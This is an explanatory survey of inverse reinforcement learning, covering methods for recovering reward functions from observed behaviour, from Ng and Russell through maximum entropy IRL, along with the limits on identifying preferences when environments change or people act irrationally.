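Zhang and Parkes's designer could learn what an agent valued by offering it rewards and watching how it responded. Often an observer cannot offer rewards and has only a record of what the agent did. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from such a record.

Russell (1998) posed the problem in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. He asked how to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given:

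- a record of how the agent behaves over time and in varied circumstances;
- a record of what the agent's senses take in;
- a model of the environment.

For the office worker with the mail agent, these would be a log of what she did with each message, a log of what was on her screen, and a description of how the mail system works. Without the screen log, an observer might conclude that she didn't care about a message she had never seen. The observer has to find a number for every state, whereas a goal recogniser chooses from a list of goals.

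Russell wanted to model the behaviour of people and animals, whose rewards nobody can look up. A zoologist can watch a bee choose flowers but can't ask it how it weighs nectar against flying time. According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021), Russell also argued that a reward function transfers to new situations better than a policy does. If a bridge closes, a policy copied from a taxi driver's usual turns is of little use, but a reward function that records how much she dislikes tolls and hills can still rank the remaining routes.

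This argument has some experimental support. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) report in their survey that Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared programs that first estimated a reward with programs that copied the behaviour directly. When the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same, estimating the reward often just added error. When the environment changed, the programs that estimated a reward did clearly better.

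Other fields had studied versions of the problem for decades. Economists inferred preferences from purchases using the principle of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a given control rule is optimal for some cost function. Researchers in biomechanics found that simple objectives, such as keeping a movement as smooth as possible, could explain how primates move their limbs. Russell framed the question so that reinforcement learning researchers could work on it, but he did not propose an algorithm.

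*Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001) treats observed choices as constraints on a utility function. Suppose a patient can live with an illness or have an operation that cures her with probability 0.9 and otherwise kills her, where a cure has utility 1 and death has utility 0. If she refuses, the utility of living with the illness must be at least 0.9. If she would accept an operation with a 0.97 chance of success, it is at most 0.97. Each choice narrows the range of possible utilities. In a Markov decision process the constraints are harder to write down, because one action affects the rewards at every later step.

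### When a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In the simplest case, the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, the number of states is finite, and the reward depends only on the state. The symbols are these:

- R is a column of numbers, the unknown reward of each state.
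- π is the demonstrator's policy.
- P_π is a table of transition probabilities. The entry in row s and column s′ is the chance of going from state s to state s′ when the demonstrator follows π.
- P_a is the same table for somebody who takes action a in every state.
- γ is the discount factor.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- V is a column of numbers, the expected return from each state under π.

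The return from a state is the reward there plus the discounted return from wherever the policy leads next:

V = R + γP_πV

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP_π)V = R, and solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R

Each entry in the inverse matrix is the expected discounted number of visits the demonstrator makes to one state after starting from another. The formula multiplies each of these numbers by the reward for the state visited and adds up the results.

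A policy is optimal exactly when changing a single action, and following the policy afterwards, never improves the return. The reward of the current state is the same whatever she does there, so only the next state matters. The policy must therefore lead to next states at least as good, on average, as those any other action would lead to:

P_πV ≥ P_aV for every action a

Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

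(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a

Each row corresponds to a state, and the inequality must hold in every row. The observer knows everything except R, so each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

### Two states and two actions

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always work. The demonstrator switches from A to B and then stays at B for good. With γ = 0.9, the returns are

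V(B) = R(B) + 0.9R(B) + 0.81R(B) + … = 10R(B)

V(A) = R(A) + 0.9 × 10R(B) = R(A) + 9R(B)

In both states, the demonstrator's action takes her to B and the alternative would take her to A. Her policy is therefore optimal if V(B) is at least as large as V(A). Subtracting one line from the other gives

V(B) − V(A) = R(B) − R(A) ≥ 0

So the demonstration shows only that R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B fit, and so do 99 and 100. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because every policy is optimal when the rewards are equal. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the demonstrator stays at B.

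The difference matters when the world changes. Suppose she can now also move to a state C with a reward of 50. If her rewards for A and B are 0 and 1, she should leave for C, but if they are 99 and 100, she should stay. The observer can't predict which she will do.

### Choosing with a linear program

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by adding preferences about what a good explanation looks like. They preferred rewards that make the demonstrator's action clearly better than the next best one, and they preferred small rewards, ideally with zero in most states. Their program chooses R to maximise

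(sum over states of the gap between the demonstrated action and the best alternative) − λ × (sum over states of |R(s)|)

subject to the optimality condition and an upper limit on the size of each reward. The number λ sets how heavily the program penalises large rewards. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers can solve efficiently even when it has many unknowns.

In the two-state case, measuring the gap by the value of the next state, the program maximises

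2 × (R(B) − R(A)) − λ × (|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

If no reward may exceed 1 in size and λ is less than 2, the answer is R(A) = −1 and R(B) = 1. If λ is more than 2, both rewards are 0. The program gives a definite answer even though the data do not determine one. R(A) is −1 only because the program's objective favours large gaps, since nothing in the demonstration suggests that the demonstrator dislikes A.

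Ng and Russell tested the method on a small grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square. The agent can move in four directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random one. Given the best policy, the program recovered a reward close to the true one. Raising λ made the recovered reward simpler, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) shows with figures from the paper.

A grid has few enough squares to give each its own reward, but a continuous environment has infinitely many states. For continuous environments, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe a state, and looked for the weights. They tested this on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 for every step until the car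 reaches the top. Ng and Russell used 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position as features, and the reward they recovered had much the same structure as the true one.

In both experiments the demonstrator behaved optimally and the true reward was simple. A preference for simple rewards is likely to work well under those conditions, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work with people, who make mistakes and care about many things at once.

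A third algorithm needs only sample runs instead of the whole policy. It starts with a random policy and looks for weights that make the demonstrator's average return exceed that policy's by as much as possible. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies being compared with the demonstrator's, and repeats the search.

### Matching features instead of finding the reward

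Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this loop into a method with a guarantee. They were interested in tasks such as driving, which involves trading off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. Both could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They set out to find a policy as good as the demonstrator's, even if they never identified the demonstrator's reward function.

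The method takes a model of the environment, a list of features and some demonstrations. The features of a state s form a list φ(s) of numbers between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 if it isn't. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. They then defined the feature expectations of a policy as the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to collect:

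μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The expected return of a policy π is w·μ(π), where w is the vector of reward weights and μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same return for any w, so a program that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations also matches the demonstrator's return, without having to recover w.

The algorithm runs as follows:

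1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any starting policy and compute its μ.
2. Find the weights, in a list of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, t.
3. If t is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. Add it to the list and go back to step 2.

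In the two-state world, let the features be "at A" and "at B", and suppose the demonstrator starts at A. She spends one step there and the rest at B, so μ_E = (1, 9). If the starting policy is to stay at A forever, it has μ = (10, 0). The weights that best separate the two are about −0.71 for A and 0.71 for B. The best policy for these weights is to switch to B and stay, which has μ = (1, 9). The margin is now zero, so the algorithm stops. Even if the true weights were 0 for A and 1 for B, the learned policy would be as good as the demonstrator's.

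When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on its list has a return within ε of the demonstrator's under the true reward. The designer can look through the policies and choose one, or the program can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to μ_E.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops, and that it is enough to have m demonstrations, where

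m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, which is a great advantage in large environments. It is conservative, though. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 on returns that can't exceed 10, and a 5 per cent chance of failure, it gives about 19,000 demonstrations.

In practice, far fewer sample runs were enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. The algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few sample runs. A program that copied the demonstrator's action on each square needed many more, because it moved at random on any square the demonstrator had not visited in those runs.

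### Five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng built a simulated motorway for the driving experiment. The car travels at a constant 25 metres a second, faster than all the other traffic, and can steer into any of three lanes or onto the verge on either side. Five features record which of these five positions it is in, and ten more record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some very dangerous. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection.

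| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions and prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

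The demonstrators in the last two rows both spent 6 per cent of the time in collision, so their collision rates alone could not distinguish them. One was chasing cars, while the other didn't steer round them. The learned weight on collisions is large for the first and close to zero for the second, whose policy instead has a weight of 0.813 on the middle lane.

Abbeel and Ng's theory doesn't guarantee that the weights will make sense in this way. Abbeel and Ng judged by eye whether the program had picked up each style, since nobody had written a true reward to measure it against. The learned policies differed from the demonstrations in places. The nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the right lane, while the policy learned from that driver spent 58 per cent.

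The method depends heavily on the choice of features. If a single feature recorded the average distance to the car in front, a driver who always keeps 20 metres back would have the same feature expectations as a policy that keeps 40 metres back on half its trips and drives bumper to bumper on the rest. Abbeel and Ng avoided this by giving each distance its own feature. If the true reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, performance falls in proportion to the error.

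The method treats the ambiguity about the reward as unimportant, which is correct only in the environment where the demonstrations took place, because the proof compares two policies in that same environment. If the environment changes, the learned weights may lead to behaviour the demonstrator would have avoided. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover transfer to new situations, which was Russell's reason for wanting a reward function.

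In the best-known application of inverse reinforcement learning, researchers successfully taught a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Arora and Doshi describe how the researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train the helicopter.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that an observer usually has too little information to identify a single reward function and should assign a probability to each one instead. Their method needs a model of the environment and a record of the demonstrator's actions in the states where she was observed. It doesn't need her whole policy, and it allows her to make mistakes. The observer must also supply a prior, which is the probability of each reward function before the observations.

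The method assumes that the demonstrator is more likely to take an action the better it is:

P(action a in state s | R) is proportional to e^(α × Q*(s, a, R))

Q*(s, a, R) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if the reward function is R. The number α represents how reliable the demonstrator is. If α is 0, she acts at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. For each reward function, the observer multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed actions, multiplies the result by the prior, and then scales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, which is the probability of each reward function after the observations.

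Suppose the observer in the two-state world considers three possibilities for the rewards of A and B, each equally likely at first, and sets α = 1 and γ = 0.9. She sees the demonstrator switch from A to B and then stay there.

| R(A), R(B) | Chance of each observed action | Chance of both | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 60% |
| 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 30% |
| 1, 0 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 10% |

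After eight more steps at B, the probability of the first possibility rises to 97 per cent. The all-zero reward satisfies Ng and Russell's condition, but it fits this behaviour poorly because it implies that the demonstrator chooses between actions with equal probability at every step.

Watching the agent for longer would not change how probable rewards of 99 and 100 are relative to rewards of 0 and 1, because both pairs differ by 1 and so lead to the same behaviour. Only the prior can make one pair more probable than the other. Ramachandran and Amir suggested several priors for different problems. One favours rewards close to zero, for environments where most states don't matter, and another favours values at the two extremes, for tasks with a few goal states. They also proved that Ng and Russell's program, when given a complete and optimal policy, finds the most probable reward under the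 first kind of prior. Its penalty on large rewards is therefore equivalent to assuming that rewards are usually close to zero.

For most problems nobody can calculate the posterior directly, so Ramachandran and Amir's program takes samples from it:

1. Pick a reward function at random and find its best policy.
2. Pick a slightly different reward function.
3. Check whether the old policy is still the best. If it isn't, update it, which usually takes only a few steps.
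4. Move to the new reward function if it is more probable than the old one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat many times and average the reward functions visited.

A further theorem shows that an agent acting on uncertain beliefs gets the highest expected return by following the best policy for the average reward. In the example, the average after two observations is 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, so the agent should go to B. This is the best choice on average, but it ignores how bad the outcome would be if a less likely reward were the true one.

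Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of simulated demonstrator had stopped learning shortly before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came much closer to the true rewards, and its policies did better under them. However, the comparison favours the Bayesian method because Ng and Russell's algorithms assume an optimal demonstrator, and neither demonstrator was optimal. Arora and Doshi point out that the distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of success. Rewards of 0 and 1 are far from 99 and 100, but they produce the same behaviour in the original two-state world.

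The method still assumes that the demonstrator isn't exploring to find out what she likes and that her policy doesn't change over time. The observer also has to choose α, and a wrong choice distorts the inferred reward. A reward of 2 at B with α = 0.5 predicts the same actions as a reward of 1 with α = 1, so the observer can't tell from the actions whether the demonstrator is careless with a strong preference or careful with a weak one.

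### Spreading the probability over whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to matching features but noticed a further ambiguity, since different models of behaviour can match the same feature averages. Suppose three routes across a town have 0, 1 and 2 hard turns, and drivers make an average of one hard turn per trip. A model matches this average if every driver takes the one-turn route, if half take each of the other two, or if a third take each of the three. Abbeel and Ng's method would accept any of these models.

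Ziebart and colleagues chose the model with the most entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. In this case that is a third for each route. The idea is to assume nothing about the drivers beyond what the data show, whereas the model in which everybody takes the middle route claims that nobody ever uses the others. When actions have certain results, the model with the most entropy always has the form

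P(route) is proportional to e^(w · f(route))

where f(route) lists the total of each feature along the route and w lists the weights. The exponent is the reward for the whole route, so two routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and a route becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls.

To find the weights, the program starts with a guess and repeatedly corrects it. Suppose drivers average half a hard turn per trip, and the program starts with a weight of 0. It then predicts that drivers will take each route on a third of trips and average one hard turn. That is too many, so the program lowers the weight. It stops at a weight of about −0.83, where the routes have probabilities of 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent and the average is 0.5 turns. The same procedure works with many features, and because the problem has a single peak, the program can't get stuck at a poor answer.

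The method produces a set of weights and a probability for every route, including routes nobody took. The weight on a feature is still uncertain if the feature doesn't differ between routes. If all three routes had exactly four traffic lights, any weight on traffic lights would fit the data.

This model differs from Ramachandran and Amir's because it assigns probabilities to whole routes instead of single actions. Suppose a driver can take one road straight to her destination, or another that forks into two branches, and all three routes are equally good. If she chooses one action at a time, she takes each road half the time and so uses each branch a quarter of the time. Under the maximum-entropy model, each route has a probability of a third. Ziebart and colleagues preferred this because it makes equally good routes equally likely. But it can describe a driver less well. If the branches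 go round opposite sides of a small square, the model predicts that she will take the road with the square on two trips out of three, even though the square gives her no reason to prefer that road.

### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS data from taxis in Pittsburgh. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, describes the data as covering 25 drivers and over 100,000 miles. The model represented the road network as a Markov decision process with hundreds of thousands of states and described roads with 22 features, including road type, speed, number of lanes and the kind of turn from one road to the next. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto reproduce the results.

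| Model | Average match with the driver's route | Routes matched by more than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action, similar to Ramachandran and Amir | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Cheapest route under the action model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model was the best of the five, but only slightly better than the action-by-action models. Most of the improvement over the travel-time model came from learning the drivers' preferences at all. Even the best model missed about a fifth of the average route, perhaps because drivers knew about roadworks and traffic that the 22 features left out. Still, the demonstrations came from people doing their ordinary work, whereas the earlier experiments used simulated demonstrators. The program could also use what it had learned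 to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

The original model has a flaw when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a road over a drawbridge has a reward of 2 if the bridge is down and −10 if it is up, each with probability 0.5, while a safe road has a reward of 0. The bridge road's average reward is −4, so a sensible driver avoids it. But the model gives so much weight to the lucky outcome that it predicts she will take the bridge road 79 per cent of the time. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which doesn't let a person's choices depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. It predicts that she will take the bridge road about 2 per cent of the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called the corrected method the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

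### Recovering the rewards of a language model

Inverse reinforcement learning usually requires a model of the environment, which can be hard to get for a road or a helicopter. A language model's environment is trivial to model, because the state is the text so far, an action is choosing the next word or part of a word, and the result is the text with that piece added.

Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used the method to study language models already trained to avoid toxic text. They treated the language model as the demonstrator and tried to recover the reward function that its training had instilled. They then used the recovered rewards to train new models, which also learned to produce less toxic text. But as in the two-state world, more than one reward function could explain the same behaviour.

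## What behaviour cannot reveal about goals

An observer who tries to recover a reward function from behaviour can fail for three separate reasons, even with unlimited data:

- Several reward functions may explain the same behaviour equally well.
- Reward functions that agree in one environment may disagree in another.
- People do not act optimally, so the observer has to guess how their choices relate to what they want.

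After Ng and Russell, researchers worked out exactly which rewards, besides the all-zero one, an observer cannot rule out from behaviour, and when this ambiguity causes harm.

### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Some differences between reward functions never matter. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doubling every reward, or adding 5 to the reward of every state, leaves the best policies the same in every environment. The same amount must be added to every state, though, which is why the two explanations in the earlier two-state example stopped predicting the same behaviour once a third state appeared.

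Other differences between reward functions are harmless only until the environment changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogued them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, for rewards that can depend on the state, the action and the next state. One is the potential-based bonus from the shaping theorem. Another, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average reward the same.

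Suppose an office worker can phone a client or send an e-mail. The client answers half of her calls, and the rest go to voicemail. She nearly always phones. Perhaps an answered call is worth 10 to her, voicemail 0 and an e-mail 4, so phoning is worth 5 on average. Or perhaps she is shy, and voicemail is worth 10 and an answered call 0. Phoning is still worth 5 on average, so she behaves the same way, and we can't tell which explanation is right however many of her calls we observe.

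Researchers call the error-prone demonstrator in Ramachandran and Amir's model Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and colleagues proved that shaping and redistribution are the only changes to the reward that leave this demonstrator's policy the same. Neither alters the ranking of policies in the demonstrator's environment. A program that will work in the same environment can therefore use any reward function that fits the demonstrator's behaviour, provided the model of the demonstrator is right.

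An optimal demonstrator reveals less. In this case a reward function fits if the observer can give every state s a value ψ(s) such that, for every action a,

average of [R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for exactly the actions that the demonstrator treats as optimal. The other actions can fall short by any amount. If the worker always phones and never writes, her rewards for a call, an e-mail and a letter could be 3, 2 and 0, or 3, 0 and 2. If the phone line fails, a program with the first reward function will send an e-mail, and one with the second will post a letter. Had she occasionally slipped and sent an e-mail, but hardly ever a letter, her mistakes would have shown which of the two she preferred.

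### When the environment changes

Suppose the client goes on holiday and every call goes to voicemail. If the worker wants to reach the client, a program acting for her should now send an e-mail, but if she is shy, it should keep phoning. The observer's data fit both explanations equally well, so whether the program e-mails or phones depends on which explanation the learning program happened to pick.

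Even a tiny change in the environment can have this effect. If the client answers 50 per cent of calls, rewards of 1,000,005 for an answered call and −999,995 for voicemail also average 5, and swapping the two rewards gives the same average. If the client starts to answer 51 per cent of calls, phoning becomes worth an average of 20,005 under the first assignment and −19,995 under the second.

A change in the discount factor can do the same. Suppose somebody can take a reward of 6 now or wait one step for 10. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 9, so she waits. A potential-based bonus could turn the rewards for waiting into −900 now and 1,010 one step later. Waiting is still worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 9. But if γ falls to 0.89, waiting is worth 8.9 under the original rewards and −1.1 under the altered ones, so a program using the altered rewards takes the 6.

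Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the disagreement between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, two reward functions that explained the original behaviour equally well can be 1 apart. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, in any environment where actions make a difference. This undermines Russell's argument that a reward function transfers to new situations better than a policy does, because although the demonstrator's true reward does transfer, the observer may have recovered a different one.

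These are worst cases that rely on unusual rewards. Hardly anybody values a phone call at a million, and a Bayesian observer whose prior favours small rewards would give that explanation almost no weight. The redistribution problem also arises only when rewards depend on what happens after the action. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives a case where outside knowledge helps. If the observer knows that only a single transition carries reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best, so assuming the wrong one does no harm. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee based on behaviour alone. An observer with a good prior can still do well, but part of the conclusion then rests on the prior and cannot be checked against the data.

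### Watching the same agent in several environments

Amin and Singh's remedy was to watch the agent in more than one environment. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y and prefer shortest paths that pass through y. Its behaviour in a second maze with different walls shows that y does carry a reward. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, and the agent goes to y, which gives the observer some idea of how the two rewards compare.

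If the observer can design any environment, a short procedure recovers the whole reward function, apart from its units and the constant:

1. Put the states in pairs, and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Repeat with the winners until one state is left, which is the best. Find the worst state in the same way.
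2. In every other state, let the agent either stay or accept a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst. Adjust the odds until it is indifferent. If it is indifferent at a 30 per cent chance of the best state, the reward is 30 per cent of the way from worst to best.

The gamble plays the same part as the risky operation in Chajewska and colleagues' example. The procedure needs few environments because each one can test every state at once. With 64 states, it takes six environments to find the best state, six to find the worst, and seven more to estimate every other state's reward to within 1 per cent of the range between the worst and best rewards.

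Amin and Singh thought it unrealistic for an observer to have such complete control over an environment, so they also tested one who could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. After each maze, a greedy method chose the next maze that would rule out the most remaining reward functions if the agent responded in the least informative way.

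| Method | Largest error on any square |
|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | More than 5 |
| 25 mazes chosen at random, better of two methods | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes chosen by the greedy method | 0.27 |

The greedy method needed 16 mazes to match what random choice achieved with 25. This is good evidence that varying the mazes helps, and that choosing them deliberately helps more. But the agent was a simulation that always acted optimally and could easily be moved to a new maze. An employer who wants to know why a worker phones people can't change her office 25 times to find out.

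A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), aimed to predict what a person would want in new tasks. Its discussion of related work notes that having the person and the machine act together in one environment does not remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues similarly argued that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity only if each rules out possible goals that the other does not, and that most kinds of data from a single environment leave much the same ambiguity. They thought data from several environments more promising.

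### How wrong the model of the person can be

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses, but an observer's model of how real people choose is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate asked which errors are harmless, meaning that the observer still learns a reward function that gives the correct optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, the correct ranking of all policies.

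| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the real demonstrator tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong estimate of how careless she is |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong estimate of how random she is |

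Boltzmann rationality is therefore a much safer assumption than perfect rationality. Even if the worker's mistakes follow some other pattern, the program will learn to do the best thing as long as she does it more often than anything else.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that however small the error in the discount factor, the learned reward can be half the scale away from the true one, a distance at which the two are almost unrelated. Their 2022 paper had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. They found the new result surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely work out afterwards which one a demonstrator used.

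A slight error in the observed policy can also provably reverse the inferred reward. The proof depends on demonstrators who only slightly prefer one option to another. If somebody picks tea over coffee 50.1 per cent of the time, a small error in the count can make her seem to prefer coffee. With a stronger preference, the error would have to be larger, so this result is less worrying in practice than the one about discounting.

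Experimental results are milder than these worst cases. Skalse and Abate cite a study in which Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated many of the biases psychologists have described. A wrong model of the demonstrator could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

### False beliefs and temptation

People's discounting is a particular problem, because it doesn't seem to follow the standard formula at all. With a fixed γ, a person who prefers the larger, later of two rewards goes on preferring it as both come closer. Real people often switch to the smaller one when it is within reach. Psychologists model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward R after a delay of t is worth

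R / (1 + kt)

where k measures impatience.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built hyperbolic discounting into preference inference in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). In their restaurant task, someone walks through a town to get lunch, and an observer infers from his route which food he likes. Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 10 to him and a doughnut 6, and k = 1, so each value is divided by one plus the delay in minutes. He sets out for the café, which is six minutes away, on a street that passes a doughnut shop after four. At the start, the café is worth 10/7 ≈ 1.43 and the doughnut 6/5 = 1.2. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café, still two minutes away, only 3.33, so he goes in for the doughnut.

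A man walking to a café passes a doughnut shop, gives in to temptation and buys a doughnut. An observer who assumes he plans consistently will conclude that he wanted a doughnut all along, but that explanation fits badly if he has already ignored a nearer branch of the same shop. Evans and colleagues distinguished a naive walker, who doesn't foresee the temptation, from a sophisticated one, who does and takes a longer route to avoid it. A consistent planner would have no reason to take the detour, but for a sophisticated walker it is strong evidence of a preference for the café.

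An observer who overlooks false beliefs makes a different mistake. Suppose the man walks to a noodle shop, finds it closed and goes to the café. If the observer assumes the man knew the shop was closed, the first part of the walk seems to have no purpose, and the observer concludes that he wanted only the café. If the observer allows that he may have thought it was open, the walk shows that noodles were his first choice.

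Their program considered possible preferences, beliefs and kinds of discounting together, and used Bayes' rule to find the combinations that best explained the route. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a Future of Life Institute profile of the project, that the program recovered the preferences accurately in these simulated scenarios. The researchers then showed such scenarios to hundreds of people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. People spontaneously explained the routes by false beliefs and temptation, and their conclusions about preferences were broadly similar to the program's.

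The comparison shows that the program interprets simple stories much as people do, but not that the program or the people are right about a real person's preferences, because the researchers used the survey answers as the standard. They also chose stories in which the biases were easy to see and supplied the list of possible biases themselves.

A companion paper added short-sighted planners and procrastinators, and found that an observer who assumes optimal planning can make arbitrarily large mistakes about what they want. For example, if somebody puts off a tax return every day for a month, the observer takes each day as further evidence that she doesn't care about filing it, so more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

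### A planner to fit every reward

If listing biases by hand is laborious, a program might instead learn a person's biases and preferences together. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to do this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and on how she turns wants into actions. Call the first a reward function R and the second a planner p. Her policy is then π = p(R).
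2. The observer sees only π, and has to split it into p and R.
3. Many splits fit perfectly. A rational planner with reward R, an anti-rational planner with reward −R, and an indifferent planner with a reward of zero can all produce the same policy.
4. Since these pairs produce the same policy everywhere, no further observation can separate them.
5. The usual way to choose between theories that fit equally well is to take the simplest. But the false pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
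6. So the observer needs some assumption that comes from neither the behaviour nor simplicity.

The behaviour of a worker who answers clients promptly fits several explanations. She may want to answer them and be good at getting what she wants. She may hate answering them and always do what she likes least. Or she may want nothing and answer out of habit. A helper that accepted the second explanation would delete her clients' messages to please her, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to act.

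Amin and Singh's remedy, observing the agent in extra mazes, fails at step 4. The extra mazes help the observer tell reward functions apart because the observer knows that the agent plans optimally. If the planner is also unknown, the observer cannot distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one with reversed rewards, since both take the same path through every maze.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which concerns the length of the shortest computer program that describes each pair. Adding two minus signs to the program for the rational pair, one to the reward and one inside the planner, turns it into a program for the anti-rational pair. The indifferent pair needs only a description of the behaviour, since its planner ignores the reward. Every pair that fits the behaviour already contains such a description, because running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour.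 The indifferent pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits. The true pair may well be longer than that, since it also has to record which of the person's actions were mistakes.

People regularly infer what others want, as the survey on lunch routes illustrates, so the argument doesn't show that preferences are unknowable. But people start with shared ideas about what counts as a mistake, and a program that sees only behaviour lacks those ideas unless somebody supplies them.

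### What the replies cost

The most direct response to this problem is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Assuming that a person does better than chance at getting what she wants rules out both the anti-rational planner and the indifferent one. Boltzmann rationality is an assumption of this kind, and so is Evans and colleagues' list of biases. But somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, and observing behaviour cannot correct that decision. If the designer classes a taste for doughnuts as temptation, the program will steer a man who simply loves doughnuts away from them.

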